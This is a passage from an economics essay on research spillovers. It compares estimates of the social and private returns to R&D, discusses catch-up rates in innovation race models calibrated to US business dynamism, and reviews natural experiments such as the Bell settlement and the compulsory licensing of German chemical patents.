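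The factor of one half assumes that lost sales account for half of the fall in rivals' market value and lower prices for the other half. If lost sales accounted for all of it, the private return would be 23.7% and the social return 2.4 times as high, instead of about 4 times. If they accounted for a quarter, the private return would be 8.6% and the social return 6.7 times as high. The calculation also assumes that all firms are the same size and equally connected to each other, but Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms generate lower social returns because they tend to work in technological niches, where fewer others can use what they learn.

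Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, disputes the treatment of business stealing. An innovator that wins a sale from a rival must pay for the labour and materials to fill the order. A firm already charging its most profitable price also gains nothing from selling slightly more, because it must accept a lower price on everything else, which cancels the extra margin. A small innovator therefore gains only its own cost saving, which is less than the sales it takes from rivals. Taking customers also affects society as a whole. For example, if workers move from a rival with a high markup to an innovator with a low one, the economy loses some of the value they were producing.

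Okumura's method gives a social return 6.24 times the private return when applied to American listed firms in 2015, using the spillovers that Bloom and colleagues estimated. The older accounting gives a ratio of 2.62 in the same model economy. Both start from the same estimate of how much knowledge spills over, so the ratio can more than double without any extra knowledge leaking. The difference depends on Okumura's model of how firms compete, but the criticism of the private return seems right to me in principle, and it would also apply to the formula above.

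Studies of single innovations find a similar range using a different method. Suppose an innovation cuts the cost and price of a product from 10 to 8, and yearly sales rise from 100 to 120. Buyers save 2 on each of the first 100 units and gain an average of 1 on each of the other 20, so the yearly benefit is 220. Mansfield and his co-workers applied a fuller version of this calculation to 17 industrial innovations. Their version also accounted for the innovator's pricing, losses on displaced products and the cost of failed projects. The National Science Foundation then paid two consultancies, Nathan Associates and Foster Associates, to repeat the exercise for 20 innovations each.

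| Study | Sample | Social return | Private return | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield | 17 innovations | 56% | 25% | 2.2 |
| Nathan Associates | 20 innovations | 70% | 36% | 1.9 |
| Foster Associates | 20 innovations | 99% | 24% | 4.1 |
| Bloom and colleagues | 705 firms | 55.0% | 20.7% | 2.7 |
| Lucking and colleagues | 1,985 firms | 57.7% | 13.6% | 4.2 |

The first three rows are median rates of return over an innovation's life, and the last two are the extra output per year from one more dollar of research stock, so the numbers are close partly by luck. The case studies also count gains to buyers, so an innovation can have a social return far above its private return because it made something cheaper, even if no rival learned anything from it.

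The Innovation Growth Lab review *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) puts the social value of £1 of research at between £5 and £20. That is a total, so it can't be compared directly with a 58% return, which is a yearly flow. If knowledge loses 15% of its value a year and the interest rate is 5%, a yearly return of 57.7% is worth 0.577/0.20, or about £2.90 per pound spent. If knowledge loses no value, which Griliches thought possible for society as a whole, the same return is worth about £11.50. Much of the disagreement between such figures may therefore be about how long knowledge stays useful.

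The review also cites causal evidence from publicly funded research outside defence, in areas such as health, energy and science. Like tax credits, public research budgets can help identify spillovers, because governments often change them for reasons unrelated to what firms are about to discover. These estimates measure how much private firms gain from public laboratories, which don't race against them, so they provide little evidence about what a leader loses when its knowledge leaks.

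### Whether spillovers have declined

Weaker spillovers are one possible explanation for the slowdown in US productivity growth after 2005. Lucking and colleagues tested this by letting every estimate change every five years. The elasticity of sales to the technology pool was 0.206 in 1985–89 and 0.196 in 2010–15, a difference well within the margin of error. The social return was about 64% in 1985 and 61% in 2015, while the private return rose from 15% to 18%.

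The main exception was the digital boom of 1995 to 2004, when the effect of technological neighbours on market value was 48% larger than in the late 1980s and the harm from product rivals was 38% smaller. Both then returned to their earlier levels. Because productivity shows almost no similar change, the authors attribute the shift to investors' excitement about firms that did a lot of research.

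The ratio of social to private return is less settled. An earlier version of the paper by Lucking and colleagues reported that it had risen from 3 to 4, but the yearly figures in the published version imply that it fell from about 4.3 in 1985 to 3.4 in 2015. I would not put much weight on either trend, because the private return depends strongly on how business stealing is treated.

The estimates also pool firms of every kind, without distinguishing leaders from laggards. If knowledge flowed less freely from leaders to laggards but more freely between firms at the same level, the average could stay the same while h fell.

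### Why a spillover elasticity is not h

The catch-up rate h describes one laggard learning from one leader in the same market, while a spillover elasticity describes the average firm learning from hundreds of others, most of which don't compete with it. Leaders also gain from a spillover pool, but in the race models only the laggard receives anything. The elasticity has no time unit, whereas h is a rate per year.

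The diffusion rule of Nelson and Phelps shows why this last difference matters. If the frontier grows by 2% a year and then jumps by an extra 10%, the technology in use after one year is 1.1% higher than without the jump when h = 0.1, and 4.1% higher when h = 0.5. In the long run it is 10% higher in both cases, so the long-run elasticity is 1 whatever the value of h. We therefore cannot infer the speed of diffusion from an estimate that mixes short-run and long-run responses unless we know the mixture.

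### From copying times to h

Copying times are measured in years, so they can be roughly converted into an annual hazard rate, the rate at which products not yet copied are copied. If rivals copy 60% of products within four years and the hazard rate is constant, that rate is −ln(0.4)/4, or about 0.23 a year, which implies an average wait of about 4.4 years before a product is copied.

The copier's total rate of 0.23 comes partly from its own research effort. A copier spends 65% of the innovator's cost in 70% of the time, so its yearly spending is 0.65/0.70, or 93% of the innovator's. With research costs of βx²/2, effort is proportional to the square root of spending, so the copier's effort is 96% of the innovator's. But it finishes 1/0.70 = 1.43 times as fast. Its own effort accounts for 0.96 of that 1.43, or about two thirds. The leader's knowledge accounts for the remaining third, which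 adds about 0.07 to the copier's rate. In the form x(1 + m), the same figures give an m of about 0.5.

The table puts three readings of the evidence into the one-step race from earlier, with its invented profits and costs.

| Reading | h per year | New technologies per industry per year |
|---|---|---|
| No leaks | 0 | 0.077 |
| Only the leader's contribution to copying counts | 0.07 | 0.089 |
| All copying counts as a leak | 0.23 | 0.090 |
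| Rivals catch up as soon as they know how a product works | 1 | 0.037 |

Growth in that race peaks near h = 0.15. The two middle readings give almost the same growth but lie on opposite sides of the peak, so slightly more leakage would raise growth under one and lower it under the other. The last reading treats Mansfield's one-year leak as if a laggard needed only information, and it halves growth.

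The conversion makes several assumptions, some of them doubtful:

- A copy is as likely in the first month as in the fourth year. With a constant rate of 0.23, a fifth of products would have a copy within a year of launch. A rival that needs two years to develop one can only manage that if it started before the launch.
- The sample is typical. The 60% covers only successful patented products, which rivals have the most reason to copy, in four industries more than forty years ago.
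- One copy closes the whole gap. A leader may still have better factories or a newer product on the way.
- The average ratios describe most products. If copying costs 40% as much and takes 40% as long, the leader's knowledge accounts for 60% of the copier's speed. If it costs 90% as much and takes just as long, the share is about 5%. With a total rate of 0.23, h would then range from about 0.01 to 0.14.
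- There is only one potential copier. The 60% records whether anyone copied the product. If ten equally capable rivals could have done so, each had a rate of about 0.023.

The last assumption causes trouble for the models as well as for the conversion, because a race between two firms uses a single h for two different rates. The rate that matters to a leader is how fast any rival ends its lead, which is 0.23 however many rivals there are. A laggard deciding how much research to do is concerned with its own chance of catching up, which could be a tenth of that.

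## Catch-up rates inferred from whole-economy models

Economists can estimate the catch-up rate h for a whole economy by calibration. They build a race model of the economy, calculate the growth, markups and profits it would produce at different values of h, and keep the value whose results come closest to the official statistics. Akcigit and Ates (2019), in *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?*, used this method to estimate that h in the United States fell from 2.78% a year before 1980 to 1.09% by 2010.

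Business dynamism is the process by which firms start, grow, shrink and close. By most measures, it has slowed in the United States since about 1980. Fewer firms start, fewer jobs move between firms, and workers get a smaller share of national income. Markups, profits and the largest firms' share of sales have all risen. Akcigit and Ates asked whether a single change could explain all these trends.

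### The model behind the estimate

In each industry of the model, two firms sell identical products and compete on price, so the leader sets its price at its rival's cost and takes the whole market. Each step raises productivity by 4.4%, so the leader's markup is 4.4% with a lead of one step, 24% with five and 54% with ten.

Leaks close the whole gap at once, at a constant rate h, which Akcigit and Ates write as δ. As in the model of López-Salido and colleagues, a share φ of the laggard's own successes also close the whole gap. The model also has entrants, which are new firms that do research in the hope of getting into the industry. A successful entrant replaces the laggard. It starts one step above the laggard's old technology or, with probability φ, level with the leader. If entrants succeed at rate e, then in an industry with a gap of two or more steps

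- the whole gap closes at the rate h + φ(x + e)
- the gap narrows by one step at the rate (1 − φ)(x + e).

An entrant pays nothing for what the laggard already knew, so the model contains a second spillover that h leaves out.

### Working back from markups

Akcigit and Ates set five of the model's eleven parameters in advance and chose the other six to match six facts about the American economy around 1980. Growth mostly determines the estimated step size, and research spending determines the estimated cost of research. The share of workers in young firms helps determine φ, which is estimated at 4.23%. Markups and the profit share of national income determine h, because leaders can charge high markups only if their leads have had time to grow.

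A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that the best technology in every industry improves by 0.3 steps a year, and that gaps close only through leaks at rate h. The share of industries with a gap of n steps then settles at

[h/(0.3 + h)] × [0.3/(0.3 + h)]ⁿ

Averaging the markup over all gaps gives

average markup = g/(h − g)

where g is 0.3 × 4.4%, or 1.32% a year, the same as growth in Akcigit and Ates's calibrated economy. Rearranging gives h = g(1 + 1/markup), so anyone who knows growth and the average markup can calculate h:

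| Average markup | Implied h per year |
|---|---|
| 8% | 17.8% |
| 18% | 8.7% |
| 30% | 5.7% |

The implied catch-up rate is sensitive to the markup, which the full model does not match well. The model gives an average markup of 18%, compared with 8% in the data, and a profit share of 10.9%, compared with 6%. The 8% figure is the average of two published estimates that differ widely. In the simplified version, matching a markup of 8% instead of 18% would double the rate at which gaps close, so the 2.78% estimate may be too low even if the model is right.

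Markups also give little information about why gaps close. The calibrated markup and profit share imply an average gap of between three and four steps. At that gap, a leak rate of 2.78% a year recovers about 0.1 steps a year, a third of the 0.3 steps that leaders and level firms add. Research by laggards and entrants recovers the rest. López-Salido and colleagues matched American growth and markups with no leaks by letting 28% of laggards' successes close the whole gap. Gaps must close at a certain pace in both models, but the shares closed by leaks and by research are very different.

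### Waiting 36 years for a leak

At a catch-up rate of 2.78% a year, the average laggard would wait 36 years for a knowledge spillover to bring it level with the leader, and at 1.09% it would wait 92 years. Mansfield found that rivals usually knew how a new product worked within about a year and had copied 60% of successful patented products within four years.

The two numbers differ partly because they measure different things. In the model, a leak erases a lead that may have taken decades to build. Copying one product is more like moving up one step, which happens often in the model. About 13.6% of firms are new each year and each industry has two firms, so an industry gets about 0.27 entrants a year, or one every 3.7 years, and an entrant usually brings a one-step improvement. That rate is close to the 0.23 at which rivals copied products in Mansfield's sample, so frequent copying can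 coexist with rare leaks.

Another reason is that the calibrated h is a residual. Anything outside the model that lets leaders keep high markups for a long time lowers it. A laggard might know exactly how the leader's product works but be unable to win customers from a famous brand, or lack the customer data that makes the product good. In their companion paper, *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism and Lessons from Endogenous Growth Theory* (2019), Akcigit and Ates describe h as standing for any mechanism that lets followers learn from leaders, and name exclusive customer data as one possible obstacle. This broad definition makes the estimate more defensible but less informative about knowledge.

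The inferred fall in the catch-up rate from 2.78% to 1.09% is harder to reconcile with direct evidence than the rate's low level. Mansfield's data on copying times are too old to show a change, and Lucking and colleagues found that spillovers were about as strong in 2015 as in 1985.

### What slower diffusion does to an economy

When leaks become rarer, leads are worth more, so leaders and level firms at first do more research. Gaps then widen, and the discouragement effect makes laggards do less research. Fewer new firms enter, since they usually start as laggards. With less pressure from laggards and entrants, leaders also cut back on research. Growth can therefore rise before it falls. Akcigit and Ates suggest that this sequence might help explain why American productivity growth sped up between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s and then slowed.

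Akcigit and Ates first tested each possible cause alone. A 65% fall in h reproduced the decline in new firms, and markups, profits and most of the other trends moved in the right direction without further adjustment. A 300% rise in the cost of entry reproduced the decline in new firms just as well but left markups almost unchanged. Lower corporate taxes and higher research subsidies had little effect, even when they exaggerated both changes.

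They then let all four causes change together between 1980 and 2010. Taxes fell from 30% to 20% and research subsidies rose from 5% to 20%, as in the data. To match the trends in entry, markups, profits and young firms' employment, the cost of entry had to rise by 60% and h to fall by 60%. They then reran the three decades, holding one cause at a time at its 1980 level. Holding h fixed removed 51% of the fall in entry, 84% of the rise in markups, 79% of the rise in the profit share and 71% of the fall in young firms' share of employment. None of the other three causes accounted for more than 18% of any of these changes.

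These percentages are shares of the change that the model produces, which can be much smaller than the actual change. The table covers five trends that Akcigit and Ates did not use to set the parameters. The last column is approximate because it is the product of their figures.

| Trend, 1980–2010 | Actual change | Change in the model | Slower diffusion's share of the model's change | Slower diffusion's share of the actual change |
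|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of income | −8% | −5% | 79% | 49% |
| Market concentration | +5% | +1% | 96% | 19% |
| Productivity gap between leaders and laggards | +25% | +8% | 84% | 27% |
| Movement of jobs between firms | −7% | −9% | 49% | 62% |
| Spread of firms' growth rates | −8% | −11% | 136% | 187% |

A figure above 100% means that slower diffusion alone would have caused a larger change than the one that occurred. Slower diffusion accounts for only about a quarter of the actual change in the productivity gap, which is the most direct sign of weaker catch-up. The comparison is loose, since the 25% comes from manufacturing across rich countries and the model describes the United States. Akcigit and Ates also cite a study that found the gap didn't widen in the Netherlands.

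The results for new firms also depend on assumptions that other modellers would change. When Akcigit and Ates raised φ tenfold, to about 42%, slower diffusion explained only 1% of the fall in entry. When they made research costs quadratic, as in most of the race models above, it explained none. It still explained 50% of the rise in markups in the first version and 79% in the second. The evidence that slower diffusion raised markups is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced entry.

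The published version, Akcigit and Ates's *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?* (2023), still gives slower diffusion the dominant role in the decline in dynamism. But leaders do more research in response, which largely offsets the harm to growth. Yao (2023), in *A Tale of Sunset Industries*, notes that growth falls little in the published calibration. If so, a lower catch-up rate h may explain the distribution of profits better than the slowdown in productivity growth.

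### Welfare and the limits of the comparison

In the model, welfare rises and then falls as h increases, as growth does in the one-step race. Akcigit and Ates place the American economy on the rising side, where more diffusion would help. Doubling h would be worth as much to households as 0.7% more consumption over thirty years. This gain is modest, and it is not settled whether households would gain at all, since letting patents expire makes them worse off in the model of López-Salido and colleagues.

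Akcigit and Ates caution that slower diffusion need not be the only cause, and that each trend may have causes of its own. They show that, within one model, slower diffusion does better than the alternatives they compared. The think tank ITIF, in *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024), objects that the model assumes its conclusion by treating market power and a widening productivity gap as the causes of the other trends. This seems partly right, since the model does assume that leads discourage rivals, and a model without that link might rank the causes differently. But it doesn't assume that h fell, and another cause could have done better in the comparison.

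### What patents can and cannot show

If h fell, something must have made it harder for laggards to learn. Akcigit and Ates looked for signs of this in American patent records:

- The 1% of patenting firms with the largest collections registered about 35% of patents in the early 1980s and almost 50% three decades later.
- Firms patenting for the first time saw their share fall from a peak of about 9% to 4%.
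- When patents changed hands, the top 1% bought 30% of them in the 1980s and 55% by 2010.
- Small firms selling patents sold about 75% of them to other small firms two decades before the end of the data, and almost 50% at the end.

A firm can build a patent thicket by buying or filing many overlapping patents around one technology, which makes it risky for rivals to work on related technology. Two further trends fit this account. Since about 2000, firms have cited their own earlier patents more often, and patent claims have become longer, which usually means that each claim covers less new ground. Before then, firms were citing their own patents less often and claims were getting shorter.

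Akcigit and Ates (2020), in *Slowing Business Dynamism and Productivity Growth in the United States*, also compared industries and found that concentration, markups and profits tended to rise more where the largest firms' share of patents rose more. The link is weak. Changes in patent share, together with the number of patents in the industry, explain about 6% of the variation in changes in concentration and less than 1% of that in markups. The comparison also doesn't show which came first, because a firm that is taking over a market for other reasons would probably also file more patents.

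*Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (Akcigit, Ates and Chikis, 2023) reports that inventors, too, have become less likely to change jobs, which would restrict one of the main ways knowledge spreads between firms. It also reports that more inventors work for large, established firms, and that those who move to such firms go on to file fewer patents, and less cited ones, than similar inventors who join young firms.

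Akcigit and colleagues acknowledge that little of this measures diffusion. They write that h has "no obvious counterpart in the data" and that patent concentration is ambiguous, since large firms may patent to block rivals, to protect themselves from lawsuits, or because they have more good ideas. Mansfield's surveys add a further doubt, because they found that patents raised the cost of copying the typical product by only about a tenth. Patents would need to have become much more effective to lengthen the wait from 36 years to 92.

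The timing of the fall in h also fits the patent evidence poorly. In the calibrated path, about four fifths of the fall happens before 1990. Patent concentration did begin to rise in the 1980s, but patents were becoming broader and less self-referential throughout the period when diffusion collapses in the model.

### Other explanations for the same trends

Akcigit and Ates tested some rival explanations. For example, falling interest rates raise the number of new firms in their model, the opposite of what happened. Other researchers' models can produce high markups and wide gaps between leaders and laggards even when knowledge spreads as easily as before.

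Laggards' own ideas may have become less ambitious. Olmstead-Rumsey (2022), in *Market Concentration and the Productivity Slowdown*, used patents to measure innovativeness and found that small firms' innovations were more incremental in the 2000s than in the 1990s. In an earlier version of the paper, the key quantity is the probability that an innovation is radical, which corresponds to φ, not h. The Minneapolis Fed, in *When the disrupters lose their drive*, describes declining patent quality as a force behind both rising concentration and slower growth.

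Akcigit and Ates hold φ constant over the three decades, so their comparison cannot attribute any of the change to a fall in φ. This matters more if φ was large to begin with. At their value of 4.23%, entrants close whole gaps at about 1.1% a year (0.0423 × 0.27), so even a fall in φ to zero would lower the catch-up rate by less than the 1.7-percentage-point fall in h. At the 28% that López-Salido and colleagues estimate, entrants close whole gaps at about 7.6% a year, and a fall in φ from 28% to 22% would lower the catch-up rate about as much as the whole fall in h.

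Yao argues that research has become harder for everyone, and that laggards suffer most because research is their only way to challenge a leader, while leaders keep the advantages of their position. Assuming that research became 6.84 times less productive between 1980 and 2020, in line with American data, Yao's model accounts for most of the changes in growth, concentration, markups and entry. Akcigit and Ates raised research costs tenfold in a similar experiment and found that concentration and markups fell.

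The two models give different results because they treat learning differently. In the simplified formula above, the average markup is g/(h − g). Harder research lowers g but not h, because leaks require no research. Halving g at h = 8.7% cuts the markup from 18% to about 8%, because leaders slow down while leaks erode their lead as fast as before. In Yao's model, copying a better firm is itself a kind of research, so it becomes harder too and laggards lose this advantage. Evidence that firms must pay to learn, such as Mansfield's finding that a copy cost 65% as much as the original, favours Yao's assumption. Yao also notes that concentration has been rising for a century, which a fall in diffusion after 1980 can't explain. But markups were stable between 1950 and 1980 while concentration rose, and Yao needs a second cause, the merging of regional markets, to explain this.

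Another possible explanation is software. Maarten De Ridder's *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy* (2024) studies inputs such as software, which cost a lot to develop but little to reuse. According to Akcigit and Ates's summary of an earlier version, market power can rise while total innovation falls when firms get better at adopting new technology. In a model by Philippe Aghion and co-authors, information technology lowers the cost of running a large firm. The most efficient firms spread into more markets, which raises average markups and temporarily boosts growth. Later, innovators more often face an efficient rival that limits what they can charge, so they innovate less and growth slows. A researcher who calibrated a race model to data from such an economy would see markups rise and could conclude that h had fallen.

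*Mind the Knowledge Gap!* (Delli Gatti, Terranova and Turco, 2023) agrees that diffusion matters but argues that a single parameter describes it too crudely. It uses an agent-based model, which simulates an economy of individual firms that follow set rules. Some firms invent better machines and copy each other's designs. Others buy the machines to make consumer goods, but can use an advanced machine only if they have built up enough technical knowledge, much as in Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity.

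In these simulations, concentration and markups rise and growth slows only if inventors copy less and buyers also struggle to adopt technology. When Delli Gatti and colleagues add patents, moderate protection raises growth and strong protection lowers it. Loosening patents might therefore achieve little if lagging firms could not use the technology anyway. Early work by Akcigit and Ates with another co-author also suggests that a single rate for the whole economy is too coarse. Across rich countries, they found that diffusion had strengthened among multinational firms and weakened among domestic ones.

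## What happens to research when copying becomes easier

The catch-up rates in the last section come from models that make assumptions about how firms respond to leaks. Governments and courts have sometimes changed how freely firms can use each other's inventions, which makes it possible to observe how firms actually respond. Economists measure the effect by comparing the affected technologies with similar unaffected ones.

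In the models, a higher h has opposing incentive and composition effects. Testing these separately would take data on how much leaders, laggards and level firms spend on research at each gap. Most studies count patents instead, which mixes the two effects. In the one-step race, for example, only level firms would earn patents, so the number of patents depends both on how often firms are level and on how much research they do when they are.

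### Followers usually invent more

In 1956 the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, settled an antitrust lawsuit with the US government. It agreed to license its 7,820 existing patents for free to almost anyone who asked. Before that, it had charged royalties of 1% to 6% of the sales price. The settlement also confined Bell to telecommunications, although 58% of its patents had their main use in other industries.

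Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared Bell's older patents with other patents that had the same age, technology class and number of citations before the lawsuit began in 1949. A new patent must cite the earlier patents it builds on even if they are free to use, so citations roughly count the inventions that followed from each patent. The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. From 1955, when the terms of a settlement were becoming known, other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more than they otherwise would have. The increase was 32% among young, small firms and individual inventors, and about 6% among everyone else, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

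Four large companies, including General Electric and Westinghouse, already had access to Bell's patents through earlier agreements. Their citations of those patents did not change, so it is unlikely that Bell's fields had simply become more promising.

Citations also did not rise in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factory, so a rival that learned to make a better telephone had almost nobody to sell it to. This fits the effort rule, since a laggard that gains no customers by catching up has no reason to do research, even if the knowledge is free. But the case is limited evidence about races, because citations rose only in industries where Bell sold nothing, and the firms using its patents there were not trying to catch a leader.

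After the First World War, American chemical companies were trying to catch up with German firms, which had received 70% of the American patents for synthetic organic chemicals between 1900 and 1910. In 1918 Congress confiscated all patents owned by wartime enemies, and from 1919 American firms could license them cheaply. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, compared 336 narrow fields of chemistry in which American firms took licences with almost 7,000 in which they took none. After 1919, patenting by American inventors rose about 20% more in the licensed fields. French inventors, who could not get licences, showed no such increase.

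The size of the effect is uncertain. Patent offices often file one patent under several fields, and when Moser and Voena used only primary fields, the increase shrank to 8% and was no longer statistically significant. Fields with more licences still gained significantly more than those with fewer.

The full effect took eight or nine years to appear. A licence gave American firms the right to make German chemicals but not the know-how. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia could not make a gout drug from the confiscated patents. BASF, a German chemical company, had left essential details out of its patent on making ammonia, and American firms needed almost a decade to replicate the process. A constant catch-up rate h fits this delay badly.

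Learning also depended on a firm's own work. At the chemical company Du Pont, each licence it held raised its yearly patenting in the field by 0.051, compared with 0.014 for a licence held by another firm. Absorptive capacity would explain the difference, since a firm learns more from a process it runs itself. But Du Pont may have chosen licences in fields where it was about to make progress anyway.

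When a court cancels a patent, anyone can use the invention. The patents that lose in court may differ from those that survive, but the US appeals court for patent cases assigns its judges at random, and some judges cancel patents more readily than others. Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, used this variation to isolate the effect of cancellation, which raised later citations to the patent by about 50%, starting two years after the ruling. The delay suggests that new inventors had entered the field, since publicity from the case would have raised citations at once.

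Cancelling a patent had no detectable effect in most cases. The average increase came from computers, electronics and medical instruments, where a product often needs many patents with different owners, and from cases in which a large firm lost a patent and small firms then built on it. Galasso and Schankerman attribute the blocking of follow-on research to failed negotiations between large patent owners and small inventors.

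They found no effect on later innovation in drugs, although Mansfield's surveys found that patents raised the cost of copying more for drugs than for other products. A company that sells a copy of an unprotected drug can take the original maker's customers without inventing anything. It catches up in the product but not in research, a case the race models don't cover. A higher catch-up rate in drugs could therefore reduce the leader's reward without producing a second innovator.

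### What the original owners did

In *Compulsory licensing and innovation*, Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017) describe two possible effects of forced licensing on the owners of the licensed patents. If leads are worth less when knowledge leaks, the owners should do less research, but they might also do more, to get away from their new rivals. In an earlier version, *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (2015), they used almost 80,000 chemical patents granted by the German patent office to study what happened in Germany after American firms licensed German inventions.

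German inventors responded by applying for 28% more patents in the licensed fields after 1918 than the trend in other fields would imply. Some of the extra patents may have had little value. Owners had to pay a rising yearly fee to keep a patent, and the increase was 17% among patents they kept for at least five years.

The 50 German firms that lost control of American patents increased their patenting in the licensed fields by 91% relative to other firms, or by 35% if the data stop in 1924. The shorter period may be more reliable, because the largest firms afterwards formed a cartel, IG Farben, and divided the main chemicals among themselves. Research rose most in fields that a few firms had dominated before the war. The average number of other German firms patenting in a licensed field also rose, from 2.3 to 3.9. These results fit the escape-competition effect well, since the former leaders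 did more research as rivals came closer.

This is a milder test than it looks because the licences covered only the firms' American patents, and the firms kept their protection at home. In azo dyes, the field with the most licences, German patenting fell from 28.8 patents a year to 24.2. Baten and colleagues attribute the fall to the collapse in demand for wartime chemicals, which left dye makers with too much capacity. A weaker incentive to do research could produce the same fall in a single field, although on average the fields with ten or more licences had the largest increases in patenting.

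Bell did less research on the inventions it had to give away, judging by its citations to them. Watzinger and colleagues found that, relative to comparable patents, Bell cited each of its old patents 0.006 fewer times a year, a fall of roughly a third from the 0.019 or so expected without the settlement. Other companies cited each patent 0.020 more times a year, and total citations, including Bell's, rose by about 13%.

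Bell's research budget hardly changed as a share of revenue. Regulators set the return Bell could earn on its investments, so it had little to gain from cutting research, and it could still charge reasonable royalties on new patents. Bell did try to limit how many of its patents became free. The settlement made patents free only if they had been published before late January 1956, and from early 1955 Bell's recent applications took longer to be published than other companies'. This resembles the shelving of inventions in the race model of Aghion and colleagues.

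Galasso and Schankerman (2018), in *Patent Rights, Innovation and Firm Exit*, found that owners cut their patenting by an average of 50% over the five years after a court cancelled one of their patents. The cut was large for small and medium-sized firms, especially those facing many large competitors, and small firms became more likely to stop patenting altogether. Large firms did not reduce their patenting significantly.

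Together, the two studies of court rulings suggest that how the loss of a patent affects research depends on the size of the firm that loses it. Small firms build on patents that large firms lose, and the large firms continue their own research. A small firm that loses a patent cuts back its research, and later inventions by others do not increase significantly.

The race models do not predict the small firms' response. A cancelled patent takes away a firm's lead, and a level firm usually tries harder than a leader. But a small firm may use its patent to raise money or to show investors that its technology is valuable. Without the patent, it may be unable to pay for research. It may also fall behind its larger rivals, rather than level with them, if they have better factories and sales networks. In that case, its response would be an example of the discouragement effect.

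### One-off and lasting changes

Most of these cases released existing inventions and left the protection of future inventions largely unchanged. In the models, this is very different from a permanent rise in h. A one-off release can bring firms level without reducing the value of the next lead, so it mostly produces a composition effect.

The table uses a one-step race with invented numbers, starting with one firm ahead and no leaks. It compares a one-time licence that closes the gap today with a lasting catch-up rate of 0.15.

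| | No change | One-off licence | Lasting leaks (h = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of each firm when level | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.089 |
| Average wait until the firms are level | 10.1 years | none | 5.1 years |
| Average wait until the next new technology | 13.0 years | 2.9 years | 10.7 years |

The one-off licence looks far better than lasting leaks because it lets the laggard draw level at once without reducing the reward for getting ahead. The licence stops helping once the new technology exists, while lasting leaks keep shortening every later catch-up and reducing effort when the firms are level.

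The result depends on firms believing that the government will not repeat the licensing. Once an invention exists, a government can always gain by making it free, so firms may not believe its promise to stop. Baten and colleagues warn that firms may invest less if they expect repeated licensing, and conclude that governments should use it only in emergencies. The German firms they studied had reason to see the confiscations as a result of the war and not as a new patent policy.

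A one-off release of patents can still have lasting effects if it brings in new firms. In the narrow technology fields where Bell had patents, other companies applied for about 25% more patents in the first years after the settlement than in related fields where Bell had none. The difference continued after 1960, when the last of the freed patents in the study had expired. The published article by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also reports a lasting increase, again only outside telecommunications.

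### Publishing patents sooner

Before a change in the law in 2000, the American patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. It publishes applications filed since late November 2000 after 18 months, unless the inventor gives up the right to foreign protection. Opponents of the change, including 26 Nobel laureates, had argued that earlier publication would harm inventors and lead to fewer inventions.

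*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compares American and European patents on the same invention. Europe already published applications after 18 months, so the European patents show what would have happened without the new law. Among more than 300,000 such pairs, the American patents received 14.7% more citations over ten years once the law took effect, and their first citations came 25% to 29% sooner.

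Earlier publication also seems to have reduced duplicated work. Very similar patents came to overlap less, and applicants abandoned fewer applications.

Listed companies did more research after a legal change made patents public sooner, contrary to the prediction that a firm will do less if rivals can see its results sooner. Hegde and colleagues measured how much the change sped up publication of the kinds of patents each company usually files. Companies for which it sped up publication by about 16 months more raised their research spending by 4%, which the study equates to a rise of 6 to 16 percentage points in the research tax credit. The 4% figure is the same in the published version (2023).

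The 4% is the net result for firms that lead in some technologies and lag in others, so it does not show that the incentive effect is zero. A company in a field with slow patent decisions sees its rivals' applications sooner, but its rivals also see its own sooner. Hegde and colleagues' theory includes two opposing forces, cheaper invention and free-riding on others' results, and their data show only that the first was stronger.

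Spending also rose more in fields where many inventors gave up foreign patent protection to keep their applications secret. If the incentive effect were strong, spending should have risen least in those fields, because secrecy matters most there. This is decent evidence against a large incentive effect, but the inventors with the most to lose from publication could avoid it by giving up foreign protection.

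Publication is a poor match for h because rivals can read about an invention but can't sell it once the patent is granted. The knowledge mainly helps firms that do their own research, as in the catch-up rate x(1 + m), where leaks can raise the laggard's effort. A law that shortened patents would be closer to a rise in h.

### Signs that leaks discourage research

Trade secret laws make copying harder. American states adopted a model law, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, at different times, so researchers can compare companies in states that had adopted it with companies in states that had not. In a 2017 article, Ivan Png found that the stronger law was associated with higher research spending at larger companies and in high-technology industries, which is the direction the incentive effect predicts.

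Some state courts went further and let employers stop a worker from joining a rival if the new job would inevitably reveal the old employer's secrets. Andrea Contigiani, David Hsu and Iwan Barankay reported in 2018 that inventors in those states became less productive than inventors elsewhere, measured by their patents. They thought the better explanation was that inventors who could no longer easily change employers had less reason to show other firms how good they were. They did not find that the cause was fewer people moving and combining ideas from different firms.

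The two results may not conflict, because Png measured what companies spend and Contigiani and colleagues measured what individuals patent. A company whose secrets are better protected might do more research but patent less of it. Contigiani and colleagues found some evidence of a shift towards secrecy, so the fall in patents overstates any fall in research. Their explanation also concerns individual inventors' incentives, which the race models leave out because they treat each firm as a single decision-maker.

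The most direct evidence of an incentive effect comes from science that companies publish. In 2021 Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer examined about 800,000 scientific papers by company researchers from 1980 to 2015, and the patents that cited them. They treated a citation in a company's own patent as a sign that the company had used its own research, and one in a rival's patent as a sign of a spillover. Companies produced more research when their own inventions used it and less when their rivals' inventions did. Companies that became more sensitive to rivals' use of their research were likely to devote a smaller share of their research and development to science.

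This matches Jaffe's distinction between spillovers to other markets and spillovers to a competitor. It also suggests that leaks change the kind of research a firm does. A company that moves money from basic science to product development may keep its total budget the same, but later inventors in every industry will have less science to build on. A race model with a single effort variable x does not capture this loss.

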